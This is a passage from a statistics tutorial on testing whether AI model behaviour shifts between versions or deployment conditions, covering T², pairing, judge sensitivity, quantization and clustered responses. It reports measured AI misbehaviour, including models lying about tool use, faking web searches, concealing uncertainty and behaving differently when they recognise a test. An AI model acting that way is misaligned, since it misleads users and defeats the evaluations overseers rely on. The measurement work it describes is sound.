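1. Group a large collection of prompts by topic or type of behaviour, and have the original and the modified model answer the same prompts.
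2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group and ask it to describe in words how the two models differ.
3. Give another language model that description and new answers from the same group, without revealing which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. Use a rank test to check whether the scores separate the two models, and correct for the number of descriptions.

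The new answers are essential because a description based on 20 pairs may fit only the accidental features of those pairs, just as the best weights for T² partly fit the noise in a sample. The T² test corrects for this with a stricter cut-off, while Pope and colleagues set aside fresh data to test the description.

The p-values are corrected with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. With m descriptions, the method finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, then accepts the k descriptions with the smallest p-values. A list of 40 descriptions accepted this way could be expected to contain up to two false ones, whereas the Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one. The Benjamini–Hochberg error rate is reasonable when the purpose is to find leads, but too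 lenient if a single finding would block a release.

Pope and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover a known change. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They did this four times for each persona and looked for the change using only prompts about other personas. In every run, at least one validated description matched the hidden persona, and on average 65% of the groups of prompts produced a match. A persona instruction is a strong intervention, so this doesn't establish how well the method would detect a small change to a system prompt.

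They then studied three modified models with three collections of prompts. Persona covers 135 types of behaviour, BOLD looks for stereotypes, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of validated descriptions over three runs:

| Modification | Persona (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
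| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model's scores on Persona hardly changed on a standard test that looks only at whether the model would answer yes or no. In longer answers, the model often drifted to politics in Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union, apparently because some of the edited facts concerned that region. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. T² would have had little to detect in the yes-or-no scores alone.

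The model without knowledge of Harry Potter gave more incomplete or incorrect answers about people and other entities in BOLD, but the effect was weak. When one random answer was taken from each model, the answer from the model that a validated description referred to fitted that description better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A validated description may still be wrong in some details, because the test shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the models apart. Many descriptions combine several differences in tone, style and content. If a model is described as more verbose and more willing to deceive, the description could pass the test on verbosity alone. To measure how much each behaviour had changed, and whether the change was within a margin, the company would have to turn each claim into its own metric and score fresh responses.

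Pope and colleagues also warn that the method can miss rare or adversarial failures because it is based on typical answers to a chosen set of prompts. At about nine cents per description, it is cheap enough to use before a release, but they consider it unsuitable for real-time monitoring.

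## Separating the model's behaviour from everything else that differs between conditions

Hotelling's test detects a difference between two sets of averages, whatever caused it. The cause may be the model, but it may also be the requests users sent, the tools around the model or the judge that graded the replies.

### A change in traffic that looks like a change in the model

Suppose an assistant refuses 2% of coding requests and 12% of medical ones. In one month, 80% of its requests are about coding and 20% are medical. The next month a hospital signs up, and the split becomes 50/50. The average refusal rate rises from 4% to 7%, although the assistant treats every request exactly as it did before:

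before: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%

after: 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%

With 1,000 responses from each month, the t statistic is 2.95 and the p-value is 0.003. A joint test is even more sensitive to the new traffic, which shifts every metric on which coding and medical requests differ. Suppose the assistant also adds a warning to 5% of coding replies and 35% of medical ones. The overall warning rate then rises from 11% to 20%. If refusals and warnings are unrelated within each type of request, T² is about 38, with a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

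The test has correctly detected a difference, because the source of traffic is part of a condition and both averages have shifted. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the model has changed.

A shift in traffic can also hide a change in the model's behaviour. If the split had moved the other way, from 50/50 to 80/20 in favour of coding, while refusals rose to 3% on coding and 15% on medical requests, the overall rate would have fallen from 7% to 5.4%. Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*.

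We can divide any change in the averages into two parts. Let w be the share of each type of request k and μ its mean vector, in conditions A and B:

total change = Σ w_A,k (μ_B,k − μ_A,k) + Σ (w_B,k − w_A,k) μ_B,k

The sum containing the difference in μ is the part due to behaviour, and the sum containing the difference in w is the part due to the mix. In the hospital example, the behaviour part is zero and the mix part is 3 points.

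### Pairing, weighting and testing within types

The cleanest remedy is a paired design, in which the company runs the same 1,000 requests under both conditions so that the mix of requests cannot differ between them. The result still depends on which mix the company chose. If a system prompt raises refusals by 5 percentage points on medical requests and doesn't change them on coding requests, the overall refusal rate rises by 1 point when 20% of requests are medical and by 2.5 points when half are.

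Pairing is seldom possible in live traffic, because each user talks to only one version of the assistant. The company can instead assign conversations to the two versions at random during the same period. The mix of conversations then differs between versions only by chance, which the ordinary unpaired test accounts for.

If the two samples already exist, the company can *weight by type*. It fixes one mix, say 80/20, calculates the average for each type separately, and combines the averages with those weights in both conditions. In the hospital example, both months then come to 4%. For the joint test, the covariance matrix of the weighted difference is

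V = Σ wₖ² (S_A,k / n_A,k + S_B,k / n_B,k)

where S and n are the covariance matrix and number of responses for each type in each condition. The statistic is T² = dᵀV⁻¹d, where d is the vector of weighted differences. In large samples the company can compare it with the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom.

Weighting lowers the standard error for refusals here from 1.02 points to 0.84, mainly because the 80/20 weights rely less on the more variable medical replies. But weighting makes the estimate less precise when a type with a large weight has few responses. If one month had only 20 medical replies and they had a weight of 0.5, those replies alone would contribute a standard error of 3.6 points.

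Even a weighted average can miss changes that cancel. If refusals fall from 2% to 1% on coding requests and rise from 12% to 16% on medical requests, an average weighted 80% coding and 20% medical is 4% both times. *Testing within types* detects this by calculating T² for each type separately. The company then either corrects for the number of types or adds the T² statistics together. With ten metrics and two types, adding them reduces power as much as doubling the number of metrics.

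Weighting and testing within types work only if the types capture what changed in the requests. Within the "medical" type, for example, questions could shift from colds to overdoses. The company also has to assign types from the request alone. If it classified conversations by how the assistant replied, a change in behaviour would move conversations from one type to another, and the test would no longer compare similar requests.

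### The same 200 questions under six conditions

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, used a paired design on a large scale. They gave 34 open-weight models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions, which makes 40,800 combinations of model, condition and question. The task wording, answer options and scoring stayed the same. Only the material placed before the question changed:

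- Closed-book: nothing.
- Clean evidence: a short explanation by a radiologist who knew the correct answer.
- Conflict evidence: the same explanation with one distracting sentence added.
- Standard retrieval: passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, found in one search.
- Agentic retrieval: a report on the answer options, which a multi-step search of Radiopaedia produced.
- Maximum context: as much retrieved text as the model could take.

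A radiologist labelled all 865 answer options for clinical risk before any model ran. A wrong answer is a *high-risk error* if acting on it could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. It is an *unsafe answer* if it directly supports an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation, and a *contradiction* if it conflicts with the clean evidence. A model shows *dangerous overconfidence* when it consistently chooses a wrong option labelled high-risk or unsafe after being asked the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times.

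These are the averages over the 34 models, in percent:

| Condition | Accuracy | High-risk error | Unsafe answer | Contradiction | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 73.5 | 12.0 | 1.8 | 12.7 | 8.0 |
| Clean evidence | 94.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Conflict evidence | 92.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Standard retrieval | 76.0 | 9.6 | 1.9 | 11.7 | 5.7 |
| Agentic retrieval | 78.1 | 10.3 | 1.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
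| Maximum context | 74.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 11.6 | 6.0 |

Wind and colleagues then measured how much each source contributed to the variation across models and conditions. Condition accounted for 43% of the variation in accuracy, 45% in high-risk errors and 38% in dangerous overconfidence. Model family, such as Llama or Qwen, accounted for 9%, 8% and 17%, respectively. They conclude that safety in this evaluation was a property of the deployment.

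That conclusion depends heavily on the two conditions with the radiologist's explanation, which no hospital could supply for a question it had not yet answered. Without them, the average accuracies lie between 73.5% and 78.1%. By a rough calculation from the table, condition accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in accuracy among the other four, 5% in high-risk errors and 10% in dangerous overconfidence. This assumes that models differ from each other at least as much without the explanation as with it, which fits the study's results. Family is also only part of the difference between models. Another 37% to 43% of the variation is left over, which includes differences between models of the same family, such as size.

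The choice of questions also affects the error rate. The 15 worst questions produced nearly half of all closed-book high-risk errors. Without them, the closed-book rate would be about 7% instead of 12%, a bigger change than any kind of retrieval made. In an unpaired comparison, with different questions in each condition, a few hard questions could easily have looked like an effect of retrieval.

### Closed-book against agentic retrieval

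Accuracy was 4.6 points higher with agentic retrieval than in the closed-book condition, and contradictions were 3.7 points lower, but average dangerous overconfidence was 8.0% in both. Overconfidence fell in 14 models and rose in 18, so an evaluator who plans to deploy one of these models should test that specific model.

Wind and colleagues call their comparisons between conditions descriptive and ran no joint test. The averages aren't enough to calculate one, or even a t-test on accuracy. For a typical model, a gain of 4.6 points is a net gain of about nine questions. The t statistic for that gain is about 2.1 if 20 questions changed between right and wrong, but about 1.5 if 40 did. The published confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, but the gain could still be significant, because each interval covers one condition and ignores the pairing.

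A joint test for one model needs its five scores on every question in both conditions, and the difference is significant if T² exceeds about 11.5. Wind and colleagues released the model outputs, so someone could run this test now. However, several of the metrics overlap by definition and unsafe answers are very rare, so the data fit the test's assumptions poorly.

The unchanged metric could still raise T² through its correlation with accuracy, but probably not by enough to help. When a model corrects a wrong answer, accuracy rises and overconfidence can only fall or stay the same, so the correlation should be negative. If it is −0.4 and accuracy has a t statistic of 2, T² for the two metrics is 4/(1 − 0.16) = 4.8, compared with 4 for accuracy alone. That gain is smaller than the increase in the critical value from adding the second metric.

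To make a claim about all 34 models, the evaluator should average the models' differences on each question and treat the 200 questions as the sample. Treating the 6,800 pairs of answers as independent would greatly overstate the evidence, because every model received the same agentic report for a given question and one bad report could mislead them all. For the same reason, the results describe only one set of reports, and running the search again could produce different reports.

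### Predicting a model's behaviour from earlier conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, approximates pairing in real traffic. The researchers took conversations that users had with one model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tool use. After the release, the researchers tested the resulting predictions by applying the same grader to the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

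For misbehaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. OpenAI also has a standard set of difficult prompts that caused failures in the past, covering nine kinds of disallowed content. For large changes in those nine, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model scored zero.

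The predicted rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.75. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies, were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

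The simulation's prediction was worst for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the real rate more than tripled. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although it did better for most of the categories that changed a lot.

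To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again to the beginnings of its own real conversations. The model and the traffic were the same as in actual use, so any difference beyond chance had to come from the simulated environment. These differences explained most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that serves users.

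Using the same prompts removes differences in traffic, but a joint test would still have found a shift when comparing GPT-5.4 with itself. Any paired test could have this problem. An evaluator can check for it by running one unchanged model through both set-ups before comparing two models.

The problem is harder for agents, whose results depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on coding work by OpenAI's staff, a language model simulated the tools' responses. Another model compared the simulated continuation with the real one and mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool results and read-only access to network services.

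The age of the traffic also affects the error. When Williams and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

### How much the rates vary without a new model

Williams and colleagues also tracked the weekly rate of each misbehaviour in real use. The median variation within a single deployment was larger than the median change from one deployment to the next. In the categories that varied most, however, rates changed more with a new model than within a deployment. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each deployment, so not all of the weekly variation came from users.

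The formulas for T² assume that the only noise comes from which responses were sampled. If the true rates in live traffic also drift from week to week, a comparison of the week before a release with the week after it will often be significant even when the release had no effect.

Suppose the assistant's refusal rate averages 4% but the true rate varies between weeks with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With 10,000 responses a week, a test at the 5% level would find a difference between two ordinary weeks about 47% of the time. With 100,000 responses a week, it would do so about 81% of the time. More data makes this worse because it reduces sampling error but not the variation between weeks.

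The company could estimate the normal variation by comparing earlier weeks with each other, and then treat each week's averages as one observation. With five metrics and eight weeks on each side of the release, T² would have to exceed about 23 to be significant, compared with about 11 for thousands of independent responses. Successive weeks also tend to resemble each other, which is a problem for monitoring over time. Random assignment within the same week avoids most of these difficulties because the same drift affects both versions.

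### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Comparing test results with live traffic would then mix the effect of the deployment condition with the effect of being tested.

Conventional evaluations are easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The model mentioned being in an alignment test much less often in its own reasoning, in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment evaluations and 0.018% of real conversations. On every measure of awareness, the rates for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

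It is less clear how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), which tests how safely models control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. If recognition caused the whole gap, raising it from 5% to 100% would lower the unsafe rate by about 14 percentage points without any change in the model. But the gap may have other causes. For example, more obviously dangerous scenarios may also look more like tests. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, but went ahead anyway.

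Experiments that intervene on the model's reasoning or internal activity give better evidence, but their results conflict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study that found little effect in open-weight reasoning models and another in which stated awareness of being tested raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate on a safety benchmark. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

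Treating awareness as another type and comparing only the responses that do not mention a test can introduce a new bias, because awareness is part of the response. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) took reasoning in which a model had said it was facing a safety test, and had the model continue with that sentence either kept or removed. When the published counts are pooled, the model refused 74.6% of the time with the sentence and 73.5% without it. Among the continuations without the sentence, it refused 76.3% of the time when it brought up testing again and 67.2% when it did not. The sentence itself seems to matter much less than this 9-point gap suggests, although the model brought up testing again in about 69% of the cases where the sentence had been removed. The study does not report a comparison restricted to continuations without further awareness as a finding, because different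 processes had selected the two groups.

It is safer to measure awareness separately in each condition. The AI company Reflection did this for its model Beam in the *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026). In most of the company's safety evaluations, Beam mentioned being tested about as often as it did on deployment prompts. It did so more often in the jailbreak tests, partly because it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Similar rates are reassuring but not conclusive, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

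If a new system prompt makes every conversation look more artificial, the model could give safer replies to the same requests for that reason alone, so pairing the prompts does not remove this confound.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Most safety metrics come from a second language model, the judge, which reads each reply and decides whether it is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this decision depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged those answers with 12 prompts. The prompts all used the same definition of harm but differed in phrasing, in whether they gave the judge an expert persona, and in whether the judge assessed claims one by one or the reply as a whole.

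| Model that answered | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

The average difference was 13.4 points. Most of it came from the phrasing, since prompts with the same structure and the same kind of persona still differed by up to 20.1 points.

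The answers never changed, so all of these differences came from the judge. For DeepSeek V3, the published confidence interval implies that the gap between the two extreme prompts is about 11 standard errors. Any reasonable test would find it significant, with or without other metrics.

An evaluator cannot correct for a new judge prompt by subtracting a constant, because the effect varied between models (see the table) and even more between topics. The largest difference was 39.6 points for copyright and zero for harassment. If the company tracked harmful compliance by topic as separate metrics, a new judge prompt would change some of them a lot and leave others unchanged, much as a real change in the model would. Zhang did not compare the verdicts with human ones, so we cannot tell from the study which prompt was most accurate.

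If the company has kept the old replies, it can grade both conditions with the same judge and prompt, and grade the old replies again if either changes. Williams and colleagues did this when they recalculated GPT-5's earlier test results after the graders had changed.

A fixed judge can still bias the comparison if its errors depend on the style of the reply. Zhang cites a study in which small changes of style increased the share of harmful replies a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. A system prompt that makes the assistant more formal could therefore lower the measured rate of harm while the true rate stays the same. To check for this, the company would need people to grade a sample of replies from each condition without knowing which condition each reply came from.

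### A quality score that misses a loss of refusals

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* describes the opposite problem, in which behaviour changes but the metric that evaluators watch does not show it. The study covers *quantized* models, which are compressed by storing them at lower precision. Developers often check a quantized model's general quality scores first and test its safety only if those scores have dropped. To find out whether this shortcut is safe, the study ran the same quality and safety tests on 51 combinations of model and storage format.

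In nine of the 51 cases, quality held up or improved while the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. These are three of the nine, with the change in percentage points compared with the same model at higher precision. BERTScore measures how closely a reply matches the meaning of a reference answer.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals of harmful requests |
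|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |

A developer who looked only at quality would probably have approved all three. Seven of the nine cases were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for storing models at 4 bits per number. A second judge relabelled 11,470 answers and none of these cases changed category, so the choice of judge does not account for the pattern.

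The study also calculated the correlation between each quality metric and each safety metric separately for each model. For all 36 pairs of metrics, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. A single correlation pooled across models would hide this. This is Simpson's paradox again, with models in place of types of request. Some of the sign changes are probably due to chance, because there were only six models and at most nine formats for each. The nine cases are stronger evidence, because losses of 12 to 68 points are too large to dismiss as noise.

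A joint test on quality scores alone would also have missed these failures, or would have detected only an improvement. If the refusal rate is among the metrics, a separate test of that rate detects a 68-point fall as easily as T² does.

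## Whether data from language models meet the test's assumptions

The p-value of T² is correct only if the data meet certain assumptions. NCSS's *Hotelling's Two-Sample T2*, the manual page of a statistics program, lists three for the unpaired test: the observations follow a multivariate normal distribution, the two samples are independent, and the two conditions have the same covariance matrix. The observations within each sample must also be independent, and the covariance matrix must have an inverse. Data from language models can break any of these assumptions. Scores that aren't normal usually matter little in a large sample, but repeated responses to the same prompt can produce a false alarm in most comparisons.

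### Ten responses to each prompt

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so evaluators often collect several responses to each prompt. These responses resemble each other, because some requests draw a refusal nearly every time and others almost never do. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of a metric's variance that comes from differences between prompts. With m responses per prompt, the true variance of a condition's average exceeds the variance for independent responses by a factor called the *design effect*:

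design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The formula comes from survey research, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to texts that share an author.

Suppose the company compares two conditions using different prompts in each. It collects ten responses per prompt and scores them on five independent metrics, each with an ICC of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. If the company treats every response as a separate observation, it underestimates the variance 5.5-fold, and T² comes out 5.5 times too large. With nothing shifted, the joint test's false-alarm rate is

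P(5.5 × χ²₅ > 11.07) = P(χ²₅ > 2.01) = 0.85

where χ²₅ is a chi-squared variable with 5 degrees of freedom and 11.07 is its usual cut-off. Separate tests fare little better. Each t statistic is √5.5 = 2.35 times too large, so the Bonferroni cut-off of 2.58 works like a cut-off of 1.10. Each test then has a false-alarm rate of 27%, and the chance of at least one false alarm among the five is 80%.

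| ICC, with ten responses per prompt | Design effect | False alarms, joint test | False alarms, five Bonferroni tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 32% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 64% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 85% | 80% |

Adding more prompts doesn't lower these rates, because the variance stays too small by the same factor.

The simplest repair is to average the ten responses to each prompt and treat the prompt as the observation. The sample size in every formula is then the number of prompts. If some prompts have more responses than others, the company can use a *clustered covariance matrix* instead. For each condition it calculates

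V = (1/N²) Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

where N is the number of responses and uᵢ adds up the deviations from the condition's average over all responses to prompt i. The inverse of V_A + V_B then takes the place of S⁻¹ in T². When every prompt has the same number of responses, the two repairs give almost the same answer.

With few prompts, the chi-squared cut-off gives the clustered version of the test too many false positives. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (2016) instead compares the statistic with a T² distribution and estimates the degrees of freedom from the data. The degrees of freedom can be low even with many clusters, for example when the split of observations between the compared groups varies from cluster to cluster.

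### How alike repeated responses are

Measured ICCs vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The ICC was 0.258 and the design effect 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found ICCs between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs on a programming benchmark. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models judge the same items ten times and found ICCs between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark. None of these studies measured safety metrics, but their results suggest that an ICC of 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

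Repetition also has a ceiling. The m responses to a prompt are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ICC. With an ICC of 0.5, ten responses are worth 1.8 and a thousand are worth just under 2. If the company can afford 1,000 responses per condition, a single response to each of 1,000 prompts gives it 1,000 independent observations. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts are worth only 182.

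### The same prompts in both conditions

In a paired design, the differences between prompts cancel. *Who Gets Named* therefore applied the design effect only when it compared different sets of prompts. Its four models all answered the same prompts, so applying the design effect to a comparison between them would have corrected in the wrong direction.

Bhatnagar (2026), in *Safety Alignment Illusion*, tested models for bias with the same prompts in six languages. She rejected an ordinary analysis of variance because treating the repeated prompts as independent would raise the false-alarm rate. Her alternative, a statistical model with a separate effect for each prompt, is sensible. But in a comparison between languages, ignoring the shared prompts often lowers the false-alarm rate and hides real shifts, because the analysis counts differences between prompts as noise.

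Repeated responses can still cause problems in a paired design if the company matches the ten responses to a prompt in one condition with the ten in the other and counts ten differences per prompt. This is harmless if the behaviour hasn't changed on any prompt. But if refusals have risen on half the prompts and fallen on the other half, leaving the average unchanged, the ten differences on a prompt tend to have the same sign, and the test gives too many false positives. Averaging the responses to each prompt within each condition first leaves one difference per prompt and works in both cases.

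Prompts can also resemble each other, for example when they share a template or topic. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks on a benchmark covering 14 subjects. The median intraclass correlation of the paired differences within subjects was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, this still produced a median design effect of 1.88. For one pair, whose gap came mainly from a few subjects, the design effect was 31.5.

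If the company wants its conclusion to apply to new subjects as well, each subject counts as one observation. With 14 subjects, a joint test on ten metrics needs a T² of about 194 to reach significance, compared with 18.3 in a large sample, so it would detect almost no changes.

### Common failures and rare ones

The average of a yes-or-no metric over many responses can come close to following a bell curve, even though the individual values can't. If a model wrongly refuses 20% of requests, the number of wrong refusals in 1,000 responses has a nearly symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of about 13.

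If a failure occurs in 0.1% of responses, the expected count in 1,000 responses is one. The chance of no failures is 37%, of exactly one 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance would put 16% of its area below zero. The quality of the approximation depends on the expected count, so it is hard to judge from the number of responses alone.

Rare failures do the most damage when the samples are unequal. Suppose the company has 10,000 responses from the old condition and 500 from the new one, and the failure rate is 0.1% in both. It expects ten failures in the old sample and half a failure in the new one. With a probability of 61%, the new sample contains none. Its estimated variance is then zero, and the unpooled statistic, which uses S_A/n₁ + S_B/n₂, treats the new rate as known exactly. With ten old failures,

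t = −0.001 / √(0.001 / 10,000) = −3.2

The false-alarm rate for this metric is about 60%. T² is never smaller than the squared t statistic of any one metric, so this metric alone would make T² at least 10. The pooled version has a false-alarm rate of about 5% in this example because it estimates the variance from both samples together.

So few failures provide little information, whatever calculation is used. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how much a clean result on 520 prompts should change our beliefs. If the harm rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, finding no harmful responses multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77. Finding exactly one multiplies them by 1.54. By the same formula, halving the odds would require a clean result on about 1,400 prompts. If the two possible rates were 1% and 0.5%, 138 prompts would be enough.

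An evaluator can merge rare failures into a broader metric if that metric is still useful. Otherwise, they should probably leave the failures out of T² and report their counts with an exact test. In a paired design, if a failure appears on k prompts and disappears on none, or the reverse, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ. Five such prompts give 0.06 and six give 0.03, so this test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six changed prompts.

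### The November 2026 error bounds

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Cramér-Type Moderate Deviation for Hotelling's T² Statistics*, proved a bound on the error of the chi-squared approximation for two or more metrics. For n independent observations X from one distribution, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, it takes the form

|P(T² ≥ t) − P(χ²_p ≥ t)| ≤ C × E|Σ^(−1/2)(X − μ)|³ / √n

when nothing has shifted. E stands for the average over the distribution, and C depends only on the number of metrics p. The theorem requires Σ to have an inverse and the third moment, the average on the right, to be finite. A weaker version of the bound needs only a moment of some order above 2. The unpaired result uses the unpooled statistic and allows different covariance matrices and unequal samples, but the smaller sample then controls how fast the error shrinks.

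Metrics on a fixed scale have a finite third moment, but the standardised third moment is large when failures are rare. For a single yes-or-no metric, it is 1.7 at a rate of 20% and about 32 at a rate of 0.1%, so the metric with the lower rate needs about 345 times as many responses to reach the same value of moment/√n. Liu and colleagues don't give a number for the constant C, so an evaluator can't use the bound to work out the false-alarm rate for 100 prompts. Clustered samples violate the theorem's first requirement at any size.

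Metrics without an upper limit, such as reply length or the number of tool calls, can have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 medical patients and ran 100 two-dimensional tests with a Bonferroni correction. An existing T²-type statistic gave at least one false alarm in 4% of simulations when the counts had ordinary tails, and in 10% to 14% when they had heavy tails with infinite third moments. Taking logarithms would reduce the extreme values, but the test would then compare average logarithms, which can change differently from the averages of the original values.

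### Metrics that overlap or add up to one

If every reply counts as a full answer, a partial answer or a refusal, the three rates add up to one, so the covariance matrix has no inverse until the evaluator drops one rate.

Metrics that nearly duplicate each other are harder to notice, because the software still prints a result. Suppose the company records harmful compliance and also *severe* harmful compliance, which is a subset of it, much as some error categories overlapped in the radiology study. These counts, out of 400 different prompts in each condition, are invented:

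| | Old condition | New condition | t statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Severe harmful compliance | 42 | 48 | 0.67 |

The correlation between the two metrics is 0.964, and the formula for two metrics gives

T² = 0.67² / (1 − 0.964²) = 6.4

The p-value is 0.04, although neither t statistic is large on its own. T² doesn't change under an invertible linear transformation of the metrics, so we can replace harmful compliance with *mild* harmful compliance, the part that is not severe. The counts of mild cases are 6 and 0, and an exact test on them gives a p-value of 0.03. The joint result is therefore plausible, but it depends almost entirely on six responses. A nearly singular covariance matrix can hide this kind of dependence on rare events.

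Metrics that don't overlap, such as mild and severe compliance, give the same T² and make the small counts visible. To find less obvious overlaps, the evaluator can check the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted combination of the standardised metrics, and these combinations are uncorrelated with each other. An eigenvalue near zero is a sign of singularity, as NCSS notes, and the weights in its combination show which metrics duplicate each other.

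### A paired T² on action probabilities

In their study of in-context reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues gave the models a choice of five or ten actions. Dropping one action left four or nine differences for the paired test. They compared T² with the chi-squared cut-off.

Each comparison of original and rearranged records covered 5,000 independent tasks. One rearrangement sorted the record by reward. Another replaced each reward with the average for that action plus random noise that summed to zero for each action, so each action's total reward stayed the same. All of these tests rejected the null hypothesis, and the largest p-value for the basic model was 0.0002.

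In a second kind of test, two modified models extended a record with their own predicted choices and rewards. For a Bayesian reasoner, the probability of each action after an extension, averaged over many extensions, equals its probability before them. Every test on one model rejected this equality. On the other model, two of the 15 tests in one setting did not reject it, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Each test used 5,000 extensions of a single starting record. The extensions are independent given that record, so the p-value is valid for it, but a claim about records in general would need many starting records. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to the records they tested.

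They also rebuilt two of the models so that the order of the record could not affect them. Sorting then left every probability unchanged, so all the differences were zero and S had no inverse, even after they dropped an action. They reported these results as "Equal" instead of giving a p-value. The tests with replaced rewards still rejected the null hypothesis, so sensitivity to order wasn't the main reason for the earlier rejections.

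Many of the published p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰. With four differences, a p-value that small requires a T² of about 1,400, whose square root is 37. The bounds from Liu and colleagues guarantee that such small probabilities are accurate only when the square root of T² is small compared with n^(1/6), which is about 4 for 5,000 tasks. The rejections are not in doubt, but the exponents of these p-values have little meaning.

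### When the two covariance matrices differ

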